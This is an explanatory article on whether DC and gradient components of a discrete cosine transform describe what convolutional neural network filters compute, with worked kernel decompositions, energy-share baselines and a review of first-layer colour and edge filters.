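# Do DC and gradient components explain what convolutional filters compute?

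## What is being claimed about convolutional filters

A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes an image by sliding small grids of numbers, called weights, across the image. Training sets the weights. The most common grid is three pixels by three, so it holds nine weights. VGG16, a well-known image classifier, contains about 1.6 million of these grids. Nobody can read that many one at a time, so a short description of each would be useful.

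Work from 2025 and 2026 treats every filter grid as a sum of nine fixed patterns and argues that three of them matter most. These are a flat pattern, called the DC component after "direct current" in electrical engineering, and two gradient components, one changing from left to right and the other from top to bottom. It is a separate question whether a person can also use these three to work out what a part of the network detects, such as an edge at some angle or a contrast between two colours.

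### From pixels to a unit's output

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image stacks three such grids, called channels, one each for red, green and blue (Birchfield, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026).

A kernel is a small grid of weights that the network applies to one channel. At every position in the image, convolution multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. Here is a patch with a dark left side and a bright right side, next to a kernel:

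```
 patch             kernel
 30   30  120      -1   0   1
 30   30  120      -1   0   1
 30   30  120      -1   0   1
```

Each row contributes −30 + 0 + 120 = 90, and the three rows together give 270. A patch of uniform brightness gives 0, however bright it is. A patch that is dark at the top and bright at the bottom also gives 0, because brightness doesn't change along its rows. This kernel, known as the Prewitt kernel, therefore responds to change from left to right, and it has long been used to detect edges in images.

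Mathematical convolution rotates the kernel by 180 degrees before multiplying. Deep learning software usually skips the rotation, which is why the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls the operation cross-correlation. The rotation leaves a flat kernel unchanged but reverses the sign of a gradient, so readers need to know which convention is used to interpret a gradient kernel's direction.

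Most layers receive several input channels. To produce one output channel, the network applies a separate kernel to each input channel and adds the results position by position. A filter is the full set of kernels that produces one output channel. In an example from *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016), a layer with two input channels and three output channels has three filters of two kernels each. Authors use these words loosely. *Dive into Deep Learning* calls the whole stack a kernel, and much of the research on the three components uses "filter" for a single 3×3 grid.

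After the summation most networks add a learned constant, the bias, and then apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A unit is one output channel after this step. If the example patch is mirrored so that the bright side is on the left, the Prewitt kernel gives −270 and a unit with no bias outputs 0. The unit responds to an edge that brightens to the right but not to one that darkens to the right, while the kernel alone responds to both, with opposite signs.

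### Edge orientation and colour contrast

The side of a dark door frame against a pale wall is a vertical edge, where brightness changes from left to right but not from top to bottom. The top of the frame is a horizontal edge. A unit is selective for edge orientation if it responds strongly to one of these edges and weakly to the other.

A filter needs more than one channel to detect colour contrast. The boundary between a ripe strawberry and an equally bright leaf is obvious in colour but would almost vanish in a black-and-white photograph. Suppose the leaf has a red value of 50 and a green value of 150, the berry to its right has the reverse, and blue is the same in both. A filter with the Prewitt kernel in every channel gets +300 from red, −300 from green and 0 from blue, for a total of 0. If the kernel in the green channel changes sign, red and green each contribute +300, and the total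 is 600. Both filters consist entirely of left-right gradients. The second is sensitive to colour only because of the relation between its channels, which a description of each kernel separately would miss.

These two properties are the natural test cases because first-layer filters usually show them. They also appear in filters obtained by other methods. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026), a theoretical paper, computes filters directly from pixels with a mathematical operator and obtains a colour-sensitive filter first, followed by localised contrast and edge-like filters. Several of the later filters resemble a Laplacian, a kernel with a large central weight of one sign and neighbouring weights of the other. A Laplacian responds to a spot that differs from its surroundings. Its weights sum to zero and have no left-right or up-down tilt, so it has neither a DC component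 nor a gradient component. This suggests that DC and the two gradient directions cannot describe every useful kernel.

### What "low frequency" means on a 3×3 grid

The nine patterns come from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), the same change of basis that JPEG compression applies to blocks of an image. Frequency means how quickly a pattern varies from one side of the grid to the other. With only three positions, a row can stay flat, run from positive to negative, or go up, down and up again in the proportions 1, −2, 1. Combining the three options across with the same three down gives nine patterns.

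The DC component is flat in both directions. Each gradient component changes sign once in one direction and is flat in the other. These three are the low-order components, and the remaining six are higher-order. "Low" means low among these nine components. A gradient component completes its half-wave in just three pixels, which is fine detail in an ordinary photograph.

### The claim and its setting

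Frija-Altarac and Toews (2025) claim in *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* that the structure of small convolutional filters is "dominated by low-frequency bases, specifically the DC Σ and gradient components". They released the paper at the end of December 2025, and the programme of CVPR 2026, a large computer vision conference, lists it as a Findings poster for 5 June 2026.

Whether low-order components "dominate" a kernel can be measured by their share of its energy, which is the sum of its squared weights. Each of the nine patterns has a definite share because the patterns do not overlap. Frija-Altarac and Toews examined VGG16 and ResNet50, two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Averaged over layers, the three low-order components carry 79% of the energy of 3×3 kernels in VGG16 and 62% in ResNet50. Before training, when the weights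 are random, any three components carry about a third. Training clearly shifts energy towards the low-order components, though the other six still carry 38% in ResNet50, which is not small.

The choice of networks sets some limits. VGG16 and ResNet50 are both old, as Frija-Altarac and Toews acknowledge; they chose them because their basic structure is familiar. A claim about 3×3 kernels covers nearly all of VGG16 but only part of ResNet50, which opens with 7×7 kernels and relies heavily on 1×1 kernels. A 1×1 kernel holds a single weight, so it has no spatial pattern to split.

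Frija-Altarac and Toews are interested in how information moves through a network. They argue that flat kernels spread activity out evenly while gradient kernels followed by ReLU push it in a direction, and they develop an analogy with mass and momentum in relativistic physics. To justify concentrating on the three components, they report experiments in which networks restricted to those components keep over 90% of their original accuracy after training. Shukla and Toews (2026) extend the physical analogy in *A Unified Framework for the Mechanics of Information in Convolutional Neural Network Image Space* and keep the same focus.

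*The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification*, a master's thesis by Frija-Altarac (2025) with the same title as the paper, does, however, place the work near mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a trained network's internals how it produces its outputs. The thesis first describes its aim carefully, as "less about identifying semantic rules" than about how small kernels implement them. Later, straight after the accuracy results, it concludes that "for interpretability purposes" DC and gradient components approximate 3×3 filters effectively. In context, this supports a simplification used in the rest of the thesis, which plots kernels by those components and studies their geometry. But a reader could easily take it to mean that the components explain what filters detect, which the accuracy results do not show.

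### Three readings of "interpretable"

The claim that DC and gradient components "explain" what convolutional filters compute can mean at least three things. It can mean that the components summarise the weights, that they predict what a unit responds to, or, most demandingly, that they give a person a usable account of what the unit detects.

Energy shares are direct evidence of how well the three components summarize the weights. The remaining questions are how much better these three do than three others, and whether an average over a layer hides kernels that the components describe badly.

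Prediction is harder, because a component with little energy can still determine the response to a particular image. Take a kernel whose three rows are all 1.5, 0, 1.5. Its DC component is a grid of ones, which carries two thirds of its energy, and it has no gradient component. The DC component predicts the response to a uniform patch exactly. But for a vertical line one pixel wide, with brightness 120 on a black background and centred under the kernel, it predicts 360, while the true response is zero because the line falls entirely on the zero weights. Two thirds is within the range of averages that Frija-Altarac and Toews report, so this kernel's DC share of energy is not unusual.

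Thin lines of exactly the wrong width may still be rare enough that the summary predicts well in practice. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, and Frija-Altarac notes that most of the energy in natural images lies in low frequencies. Good prediction seems plausible for the first layer, which receives photographs, but is less obvious for deeper layers, which receive the outputs of other units.

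Shukla and Toews compare a filter to a template that matches particular spatial features, which gives a reason to expect that a unit's responses can be predicted from its filter's components. The comparison holds for one linear step, since among patches of equal energy, the one with the kernel's own pattern gives the largest sum. But a unit's output also depends on the bias, on ReLU and on how the kernels combine across channels. A filter that resembles a classical detector also may not behave like one. Perez and Yu (2025), in *Normalize Filters! Classical Wisdom for Deep Vision*, point out that learned filters may look like edge or blob detectors but lack the careful normalisation of classical filters, and that their responses become distorted when atmospheric effects alter an image. Measuring a unit's responses to edges at many angles and patches of many colours, and comparing them with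 what the components predicted, would settle whether the prediction works.

A usable account needs more than correct components, because a reader can still draw the wrong conclusion from them. A kernel whose rows all read 0, 1, 2 is exactly the sum of a grid of ones and the Prewitt kernel, with no higher-order component, and 40% of its energy is gradient. It gives 810 on the patch from the earlier example and 900 on a blank patch of brightness 100. A reader given this decomposition might well call the kernel a detector of vertical edges and wrongly expect the blank patch to produce the smaller response.

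The number of coefficients is a further obstacle. In the later layers of VGG16, a filter has 512 kernels, one for each input channel. Three coefficients per kernel reduce 4,608 weights to 1,536 numbers, which is a useful compression but still too many for a person to hold in mind. Each coefficient also describes a pattern in a channel whose own meaning may be unknown. Testing whether the description helps people requires human participants. Researchers could give them the component description of a unit, ask which of two images activates it more, and compare their success with that of participants who received a different description or none.

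Accuracy, the share of test images that a whole network labels correctly, measures none of these things directly. Two networks can agree on nearly every label while their individual units respond quite differently, and further training under a restriction can change how a network's units respond. Conversely, deleting a component could ruin accuracy even if the remaining components still correctly describe what many units detect.

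These dependencies determine the order of work. An analyst first decomposes the kernels, since every later step relies on the coefficients, and then interprets them, starting in the first layer, where the channels are colours and an interpretation can be checked by eye. The analyst then uses accuracy evidence to establish how much the higher-order components contribute to the task. Controls are needed before attributing the pattern to learned detectors, because the smoothness of ordinary images might produce it without them. It is worth testing the predictions against the responses of real units only after these steps, and, if the predictions hold up, testing whether people can use them.

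## How to split a filter into components

The split works on one kernel at a time, so a filter with 64 input channels needs 64 decompositions. Each one turns nine weights into nine coefficients, one per pattern. The coefficients reproduce the weights exactly, so the split loses information only if some coefficients are dropped.

### The nine patterns

Each pattern combines two short vectors, one running across the grid and one running down it. For a grid three pixels wide, the DCT supplies three vectors:

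c₀ = (1, 1, 1)/√3  
c₁ = (1, 0, −1)/√2  
c₂ = (1, −2, 1)/√6

These vectors come from a formula that samples a cosine at the middle of each pixel. *Harmonic Convolutional Networks based on Discrete Cosine Transform* (Ulicny, Krylov and Dahyot, 2020) uses the formula to build networks out of these patterns. For frequency u and positions x = 0, 1 and 2, the cosine is cos(π(x + ½)u/3). At u = 1 this gives 0.87, 0 and −0.87, which is (1, 0, −1) apart from a scaling factor. Dividing by √3, √2 and √6 gives each vector a length of 1. Any two of the vectors are orthogonal, meaning that their entry-by-entry products sum to zero.

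The pattern D with frequency u across and v down is the outer product of two of these vectors:

Dᵤᵥ(row y, column x) = cᵥ(y) × cᵤ(x)

Here are six of the nine, with each common divisor underneath:

```
 D00 (DC)       D10 (gradient)   D01 (gradient)
  1  1  1        1  0 -1          1  1  1
  1  1  1        1  0 -1          0  0  0
  1  1  1        1  0 -1         -1 -1 -1
   ÷ 3            ÷ √6             ÷ √6

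 D11 (saddle)   D20              D22
  1  0 -1        1 -2  1          1 -2  1
  0  0  0        1 -2  1         -2  4 -2
 -1  0  1        1 -2  1          1 -2  1
   ÷ 2            ÷ √18            ÷ 6
```

D02 is D20 rotated by 90 degrees. The last two, D12 and D21, combine a gradient in one direction with the 1, −2, 1 pattern in the other.

### Coefficients and energy shares

To find how much of a pattern a kernel K contains, multiply the two grids entry by entry and add the products. This is called projection:

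kᵤᵥ = Σ K(y, x) × Dᵤᵥ(y, x)

For the low-order components the sum reduces to arithmetic that anyone can do by eye:

k₀₀ = (sum of all weights)/3  
k₁₀ = (left column − right column)/√6  
k₀₁ = (top row − bottom row)/√6

where "left column" means the sum of the three weights in that column, and so on. Because the patterns are orthogonal and have length 1, the nine squared coefficients add up to the kernel's energy. The energy share of a component is therefore

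share of Dᵤᵥ = kᵤᵥ² / Σ K(y, x)²

Frija-Altarac prints the DCT formula without the normalizing divisors, as many textbooks do. If those raw coefficients were squared, the low-order components would appear to hold half of a random kernel's expected energy, when the correct share is a third. The published energy shares seem unaffected, since Frija-Altarac and Toews report equal shares for all nine components before training, as correct scaling would produce.

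Energy is a squared quantity, so energy percentages make approximations look closer than they are. If the low-order components contain 62% of a kernel's energy, the discarded part contains 38%, and the typical size of its weights is √0.38, or about 62%, of the original's.

An image patch splits into the same nine patterns. If its coefficients are pᵤᵥ, the kernel's response to the patch is

response = Σ kᵤᵥ × pᵤᵥ

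A component of the kernel therefore affects the response only if the patch contains the same pattern. If the patch's brightness forms a plane, level or evenly sloped, every higher-order pᵤᵥ is zero. The low-order coefficients then give the exact response, even for a kernel with very little low-order energy. Their accuracy in practice depends on how close the patches are to planes.

### The gradient angle

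The two gradient coefficients combine into a single gradient with a strength G and an angle θ:

G = √(k₁₀² + k₀₁²)  
θ = atan2(k₀₁, −k₁₀)

The function atan2 takes a vertical and a horizontal distance and returns the direction they define. D10 has its positive weights on the left, so the minus sign is needed to make θ the direction in which the weights increase, measured anticlockwise from the right.

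Take this kernel:

```
  0  1  2
 -1  0  1
 -2 -1  0
```

The kernel's left column sums to −3 and its right column to 3, so k₁₀ is −√6. Its top row sums to 3 and its bottom row to −3, so k₀₁ is √6. The gradient points at 45°, towards the top right corner. G² is 12, which equals the kernel's total energy, so the kernel is a pure gradient.

A gradient at any angle θ can be made from two fixed patterns by adding cos θ times a rightward gradient to sin θ times an upward one. This property is called steerability. If brightness rises steadily in the direction φ, the gradient part of the kernel responds in proportion to G cos(φ − θ), which is largest when the directions match and zero when they are at right angles. For a sharp edge, the cosine is only approximate because the edge also contains higher-order patterns.

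An edge runs at right angles to its gradient, so θ = 0° indicates a vertical edge. If the software flips the kernel, θ is off by 180°. θ means little when G is small, because rounding errors alone can give a kernel with no real gradient a precise-looking angle. A table of angles should therefore always list G as well.

### Four kernels worked by hand

The Sobel kernel is a classical edge detector like the Prewitt kernel, but with more weight on the middle row. The others are a Laplacian, a kernel with a single 1 at its centre, and a detector of thin vertical lines:

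```
 Sobel         Laplacian     central 1     vertical line
 -1  0  1       0  1  0       0  0  0      -1  2 -1
 -2  0  2       1 -4  1       0  1  0      -1  2 -1
 -1  0  1       0  1  0       0  0  0      -1  2 -1
```

The Sobel kernel's weights sum to zero, so it has no DC component. Its top and bottom rows also sum to zero, so it has no vertical gradient. The left column sums to −4 and the right to 4, so k₁₀ is −8/√6 and its square is 10.67. The kernel's energy is 12, so this component accounts for 10.67/12, or 88.9%, of it. The same steps give the rest of the table.

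| Kernel | Energy | DC | Gradients | Higher-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel | 12 | 0% | 88.9% | 11.1% (D12) |
| Laplacian | 20 | 0% | 0% | 100% (80% D22, 10% each D20 and D02) |
| Central 1 | 1 | 11.1% | 0% | 88.9% (44.4% D22, 22.2% each D20 and D02) |
| Vertical line | 18 | 0% | 0% | 100% (D20) |

The low-order description works well for the Sobel kernel. It leaves out D12, but D12 contributes nothing when all rows of a patch are the same, so the description exactly predicts the response to a straight vertical edge.

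The low-order components don't show what the other three kernels do, though each is easy to describe. The Laplacian finds spots, the central 1 copies its input channel unchanged, and the last kernel finds vertical lines. The central 1 is the most misleading case. Its low-order part has 1/9 in every position, which replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood, so a reader who kept only the low-order components would conclude that the kernel blurs the image.

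A low-order share near zero therefore does not indicate that a kernel is noise or that its function is hard to name. The line detector has a share of zero, yet one coefficient is enough to describe it. Before giving up on such a kernel, an analyst should check whether one or two of the other six coefficients dominate.

### The random baseline and the reported averages

Before training, the nine weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, so each of the nine patterns has an expected share of one ninth. The baseline for the three low-order components together is therefore one third.

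Individual random kernels vary widely around that figure. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the low-order share has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. Roughly one random kernel in ten exceeds 62%, and one in fifty exceeds 79%. A single kernel at 62% is therefore only weak evidence against chance, but chance could not plausibly produce an average of 62% over many thousands of kernels.

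Frija-Altarac and Toews report averages of 79% for VGG16 and 62% for ResNet50. VGG16 is about two thirds of the way from the random-weight baseline to purely low-order kernels, and ResNet50 is less than halfway.

An average also doesn't show how the shares are distributed across kernels. A 79% average could mean that every kernel has a share near 79%, or that 79% of kernels are purely low-order and the rest have no low-order energy. The low-order description would be mediocre for every kernel in the first case and useless for about a fifth of them in the second.

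The result also depends on how the average weights each kernel. Frija-Altarac and Toews's formula first divides by each kernel's own energy, so a kernel with tiny weights counts as much as a strong one, even though its shape hardly affects the network's output. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, collected more than 1.4 billion 3×3 kernels from 647 trained models and measured the share of kernels in each layer whose weights are all close to zero. The share averaged 12% and was more than half in about a tenth of the layers.

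Layer size has a similar effect. VGG16's first layer has only 192 kernels, while its five widest layers hold 80% of the network's kernels. An average over kernels would therefore barely reflect the first layer, which is the easiest to interpret. An average over layers would give it one thirteenth of the weight. Frija-Altarac and Toews avoid this problem by plotting each layer separately. A histogram of shares within each layer, perhaps weighted by energy, would address the other problems.

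### Two meanings of "even" and "odd"

Frija-Altarac and Toews also sort kernels by symmetry. They split each kernel into an even (symmetric) part and an odd (antisymmetric) part, and define the mixing ratio β² as the odd part's fraction of the energy:

β² = ‖odd part‖² / ‖kernel‖²

The difficulty is that they define "even" and "odd" in two different ways.

The main text of the paper by Frija-Altarac and Toews uses point inversion, which swaps each weight with the one opposite it across the centre. This leaves an even kernel unchanged and flips the sign of an odd one. A 3×3 grid has four opposite pairs and a centre. Each pair contributes one even dimension (the average of the two weights) and one odd dimension (half their difference), and the centre adds another even one, for a total of five even dimensions and four odd.

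The supplement by Frija-Altarac and Toews uses averaging instead. The even part replaces each weight with the average of all weights at the same distance from the centre, and the odd part is the remainder. A 3×3 filter has three groups of equidistant positions (the centre, the four edge positions and the four corners), so the even part has three dimensions and the odd part has six.

Shukla and Toews give both definitions and present averaging as a generalisation of inversion. The two definitions agree on a line, where the only two positions at any distance from the centre are mirror images. On a square grid, four positions can be the same distance from the centre, so a pattern may be unchanged by inversion but average to zero.

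The saddle, D11, is the clearest case. Its corners are 1, −1, −1, 1. Opposite corners are equal, so inversion leaves it unchanged, and under the first definition it is even, with β² = 0. But the four corners average to zero, so under the second definition it has no even part, and β² = 1. This is why Shukla and Toews call it antisymmetric. The vertical line detector goes from β² = 0 under the first definition to β² = 0.5 under the second. The DC component and the gradients have the same class under both definitions, so the choice doesn't affect a kernel built only from those.

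The definition also changes the baseline for random kernels, which Frija-Altarac derives for the averaging version. Normally distributed weights remain independent and normally distributed along any set of orthogonal directions of length 1. The odd energy is therefore a sum of six independent squared normal variables, and the even energy a sum of three. When one such sum is divided by the total of both, the result follows a beta distribution whose parameters are half of each count:

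β² ~ Beta(6/2, 3/2) = Beta(3, 1.5)

Its mean is 6/9, or two thirds. Point inversion gives Beta(2, 2.5) by the same argument, with a mean of 4/9.

Frija-Altarac classes a kernel as antisymmetric if β² is at least 0.75 and as symmetric if it is at most 0.25. Under averaging, about 40% of random kernels count as antisymmetric and 3% as symmetric. Under inversion, the figures are 9% and 21%. Frija-Altarac's observation that untrained kernels are mostly antisymmetric therefore holds under averaging but not under inversion. It reflects how many dimensions each class has, so any claim about how training changes symmetry needs to compare trained kernels with random ones under the same definition.

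Nor can β² stand in for the low-order shares. A flat kernel, the Laplacian and the central 1 all have β² = 0. Frija-Altarac and Toews approximate the even part by the DC component, which is reasonable when low-order energy dominates, but one of their own illustrations shows how far apart the two can be:

```
 -2  2 -1
  1 -1  3
 -1  0  0
```

This kernel has an energy of 21, of which 14 is even under averaging, so β² is one third. But the weights sum to just 1, and the DC component has only 0.5% of the energy. The numbers are probably arbitrary, so they don't show how often trained kernels look like this. Calculating both quantities is easy and avoids the assumption.

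### Other bases and larger kernels

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an alternative to the DCT that derives its patterns from the kernels themselves. It finds the pattern along which the kernels vary most, then the pattern at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. No other set of orthogonal patterns captures more of the variation with the same number of components. Ulicny and colleagues point out that the DCT comes close to this optimum for signals in which neighbouring values are alike, such as photographs, and needs no data to construct. Frija-Altarac and Toews show that the leading principal components of VGG16's kernels resemble the DC and gradient patterns.

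The disadvantage of PCA is that its patterns have no fixed meaning. Gavrikov and Keuper found similar-looking components in most groups of models, but the variance each explained differed considerably and the order sometimes changed. Component 2 in one network may therefore resemble component 3 in another, whereas D10 is the same pattern in every network. PCA also subtracts the average kernel first, so a flat offset shared by every kernel in a layer would appear in the DC energy share but not in the principal components.

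PCA can test whether three components are enough in principle. Gavrikov and Keuper calculated the entropy of the variance shares in each layer, which measures how evenly the components divide the variance. The average was 0.69, about what five equally strong components would give. It falls with depth from 0.75 to 0.5, or from between five and six equally strong components to about three. PCA finds the best components for each layer, so three fixed ones will usually miss some of the variance, especially in early layers.

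A filter can also be split into Gaussian derivatives, which are the slopes of a smooth, bell-shaped bump, the slopes of those slopes, and so on. *Structured Receptive Fields in CNNs* (2016) uses them to expand a kernel like a Taylor series, starting with a blurred average, then two gradients, then curvature terms. *Deep Continuous Networks* (2024) notes that filters of this type are steerable, and this includes the two gradients. On a 3×3 grid, the bump is usually approximated by (1, 2, 1). Multiplying it by the difference (−1, 0, 1) gives exactly the Sobel kernel. The Sobel kernel is therefore 100% gradient in this basis but 88.9% gradient in the DCT, so the missing 11.1% comes from the choice of basis.

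Because the bump and its curvature terms overlap, their energy shares no longer add up to 100%, and the analyst has to find the coefficients with a least-squares fit. The analyst must also choose the bump's width, σ. *Resolution learning in deep convolutional networks using scale-space theory* (2021) multiplies each pattern of order i by σⁱ, because the higher orders would otherwise be far smaller than the lower ones. In *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks* (2026), every filter is a weighted sum of these patterns. Some of the filters look like plain derivatives or Laplacians, but the shapes as a whole are much more varied.

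The DCT is a sensible default for 3×3 kernels, but less so for 7×7 kernels, such as those in ResNet50's first layer. A 7×7 grid has 49 patterns, so the random baseline for the three low-order ones drops from 33% to 6%. The gradient pattern also stretches across all seven pixels, which makes it a poor match for fine detail. For example, a 3×3 Prewitt kernel padded with zeros to 7×7 detects the same edges, but its low-order share falls from 100% to 4.6%, which is below the random baseline. The symmetry baseline also changes. Under the averaging definition, a random 7×7 kernel has an expected β² of about 0.80, so a kernel that passes the 0.75 threshold for "antisymmetric" may still be less antisymmetric than the average random kernel.

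Gaussian derivatives work better on large grids because σ can shrink to fit the detail. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) fits them to eight recurring 7×7 shapes from ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. Some of these shapes are about half a pixel off centre, so the fit needs a position as well as a width.

Lindeberg and colleagues also treat a filter's base level, the constant added to all its weights, as inessential, arguing that the network's bias terms can compensate for it. This nearly contradicts treating DC as one of the three most important components. Adding a constant to every weight changes the output by that constant times the sum of the pixels beneath the kernel, and a bias can cancel this change only if the sum is the same everywhere. Where local brightness varies, the DC component affects the response, so an analyst who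 drops it needs to check that the layer's inputs justify doing so.

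## Reading edges and colour contrast in the first layer

DC and gradient components are most likely to explain a filter in the first layer, where the input channels are red, green and blue and a person already knows what each coefficient refers to.

### Splitting each component into brightness and colour

A first-layer filter has three kernels, one per colour. Each kernel has a DC coefficient and two gradient coefficients, which makes nine low-order coefficients per filter. It helps to group them by component rather than by kernel. Take the three DC coefficients r, g and b, and split them into their mean and a remainder:

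m = (r + g + b)/3  
remainder = (r − m, g − m, b − m)

Then do the same for the left-right gradient and for the up-down gradient.

The mean gives the filter's sensitivity to brightness and the remainder its sensitivity to colour. On a grey patch the three channels are identical, and because the remainder sums to zero, it contributes nothing. Conversely, a change of colour that keeps the average of the three channels fixed at every pixel doesn't alter the mean's contribution. The energies also add up:

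r² + g² + b² = 3m² + (r − m)² + (g − m)² + (b − m)²

Splitting both kinds of component this way produces four readings. For each reading, the table gives the number of coefficients and the average share of energy it would have in a 3×3 filter with random weights.

| Reading | Comes from | Numbers needed | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness blob | DC mean | 1 | 3.7% |
| Colour contrast | DC remainder | 2 | 7.4% |
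| Brightness edge | gradient means | 2 | 7.4% |
| Colour edge | gradient remainders | 4 | 14.8% |
| None of these | higher-order components | 18 | 66.7% |

A brightness blob is a patch that is lighter or darker than usual throughout. Colour contrast here means a comparison between channels over the whole patch, such as more yellow than blue. A colour edge is a boundary between two colours, like the one between the strawberry and the leaf. Most real filters mix several readings, summing their responses before the bias and ReLU.

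Random filters usually look colourful in this scheme. Their three channel coefficients are unrelated and so rarely similar, which puts two thirds of their energy in the remainders. A colourful trained filter is therefore unremarkable, but a grey one shows that its channels became similar during training.

Readers can misread a filter by mistaking the channel order or the meaning of "brightness". Frija-Altarac and Toews use VGG16 and ResNet50 weights from the software library Keras, whose versions of these networks expect the channels in the order blue, green, red. An analyst who assumes that red comes first will call a blue-yellow filter a red-cyan one. "Brightness" here is the plain average of the channels, so pure green and pure blue count as equally bright. Green looks much brighter to a person, and the standard conversion to greyscale gives it about five times the weight of blue.

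### A blue-yellow filter and a grey edge

Suppose a filter's DC coefficients are +1 for red, +1 for green and −2 for blue, and all its other coefficients are zero. The mean is 0, so the whole filter is colour contrast. A uniform patch of brightness L has a DC coefficient of 3L, which makes the responses easy to calculate:

| Patch | Red, green, blue | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 150, 150, 150 | 0 |
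| Yellow | 200, 200, 50 | 900 |
| Blue | 50, 50, 200 | −900 |

The filter's output is positive for yellow and negative for blue. ReLU turns the −900 for blue into 0, so with no bias the unit detects only yellow. The network needs a second filter with the signs reversed to detect blue.

A filter whose DC coefficient is √2 in all three channels also has a total energy of 6, all of it DC. An energy chart would look the same for this filter and the blue-yellow one, but only the first responds to a grey patch. As in the strawberry example, the colour contrast lies in how the kernels differ across channels, and adding up energy over the channels loses this information.

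For an edge, take a filter whose kernels all have a gradient of strength 2 pointing at 30°, so that brightness rises towards the right and slightly upwards. The edge itself runs at 120°. With the sign convention for D10, the coefficients are:

```
               red     green    blue
 DC             0        0        0
 left-right   -1.73    -1.73    -1.73
 up-down       1        1        1
```

The means are −1.73 and 1, and the remainders are all zero. This is a pure brightness edge, and G and θ describe it completely.

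Reversing the blue kernel gives a filter that responds most strongly to an edge with yellow on the upper right and blue on the lower left. The means shrink to a third of their old values, −0.58 and 0.33. The brightness edge now accounts for only one ninth of the energy, and the colour edge accounts for the rest. The filter still responds weakly to a grey edge, so a unit with opposed channels can be sensitive to brightness.

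In both filters, all three channels lie along one line, at 30° or directly opposite, so a single angle is enough. If the red kernel pointed at 0° and the green one at 90°, the colour edge would have no single direction, and an analyst would need all four of its numbers. The short description of a colour edge therefore works only when the trained channels share an orientation.

### What trained filters look like

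In a thesis, Frija-Altarac examines the first layers of VGG16 and ResNet50, which have 64 filters each. Frija-Altarac plots every kernel as a point in three dimensions, where height represents the symmetric part and horizontal position represents the gradient. The points form no pattern before training. After training, filters tend to be either strongly oriented or strongly symmetric.

In the antisymmetric filters, the red, green and blue kernels usually point the same way, and the filter looks grey when displayed as a colour image. These filters detect brightness edges. The symmetric filters tend to be "sparse and coloured", which suggests they detect colour contrast. Occasionally a filter has channels that point in opposite directions, and a few of these in ResNet50 show a gradient from yellow to blue, like the example with the reversed blue kernel.

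All of this is based on looking at plots. Frija-Altarac doesn't count the filters of each type or measure how closely their channels agree. The plots that link colour to opposed gradients show only the five strongest filters in each network. "Symmetric" is also broader than DC. A filter with a yellow centre and a blue surround is symmetric and coloured, but its DC coefficients could all be zero, in which case the reading would contain no colour contrast. A stronger analysis would list the four energy shares for all 128 filters beside the random baselines.

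The nearest available measurement is for ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet50. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) found an average correlation of 0.549 between the red, green and blue kernels in its first layer. If the three kernels in a filter have equal energy, a correlation of ρ puts (1 + 2ρ)/3 of that energy in their mean, which represents brightness. A correlation of 0.549 therefore corresponds to about 70% brightness and 30% colour, compared with a random baseline of 33% brightness. This supports the impression that training makes first-layer filters greyer, although the calculation covers all components, not just the low-order ones.

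The average correlation of 0.55 doesn't show whether there are two distinct types of filter. The average would be the same if about two thirds of the filters were perfectly grey and the rest had one channel opposed to the other two, or if every filter were moderately coloured. Telling these cases apart requires the correlation for each filter.

Kihara and colleagues also trained a ResNet-34 to imitate a network that had learned from event cameras, which record only changes in brightness. When the imitation relied entirely on the other network's outputs, the correlation rose to 0.747, or about 83% brightness by the same formula. They sort the resulting filters by eye into three groups:

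- smooth filters of a single colour
- filters divided between two nearly complementary colours
- striped edge detectors

The second group corresponds to colour edges. The paper describes the ordinary network's filters as noisy, with much fine detail. The correlation between neighbouring weights was 0.391 in the ordinary network and 0.575 in the imitating one. It would be close to 1 for a smooth gradient across a 7×7 grid, so even the imitating network's smoother filters contain much that a gradient cannot describe.

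They also checked the effect on responses by rotating the hue of an input image and marking the channels whose output changed substantially. They marked many channels in the ordinary network's first layer and very few in the imitating network's. This fits the colour reading, but rotating the hue can also change the brightness. Rotating the yellow patch above by 180° gives the blue one, and the average of the red, green and blue values falls from 150 to 100. A filter that ignores colour would respond to that change. Measuring tuning curves at constant average brightness would avoid this problem.

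Small images seem to produce a different first layer. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares an untrained network with networks trained by four learning rules on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In all five cases, the first-layer filters show patches of opposing colours and no clear oriented stripes. A score for how stripe-like the filters are averaged 1.99 after ordinary training and 1.73 with random weights, a small difference compared with the spread between filters. Colour patches in the untrained network are expected from the two-thirds baseline. Because they appear without training, opposing colours alone are not good evidence of learning.

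A trained filter may contain a grey edge even if the task did not require one. The three colour channels of a photograph usually rise and fall together, which could be enough to align the filter's kernels. Training on random labels is one way to check.

### The hand-made classification of InceptionV1

In 2020 Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI sorted the units in the first five layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, into groups by what they appear to detect. Besides the weights, their evidence included images that strongly activate each unit, synthetic images optimised to do so, and the way later layers use the unit. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter post about the work, 85% of first-layer filters fall into two groups, one for lines and one for contrasting colours.

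These groups loosely resemble the ones in Frija-Altarac's plots, which is encouraging because the methods and networks were different. The colour group includes units with various orientations, so it probably combines what the four readings separate into colour contrast and colour edges. The line group consists of Gabor filters. These have several parallel stripes that fade out towards the sides, and they can be very different from a plain gradient. The 85% is therefore the share of units that people could place in two familiar groups, not the share that DC and gradient components describe.

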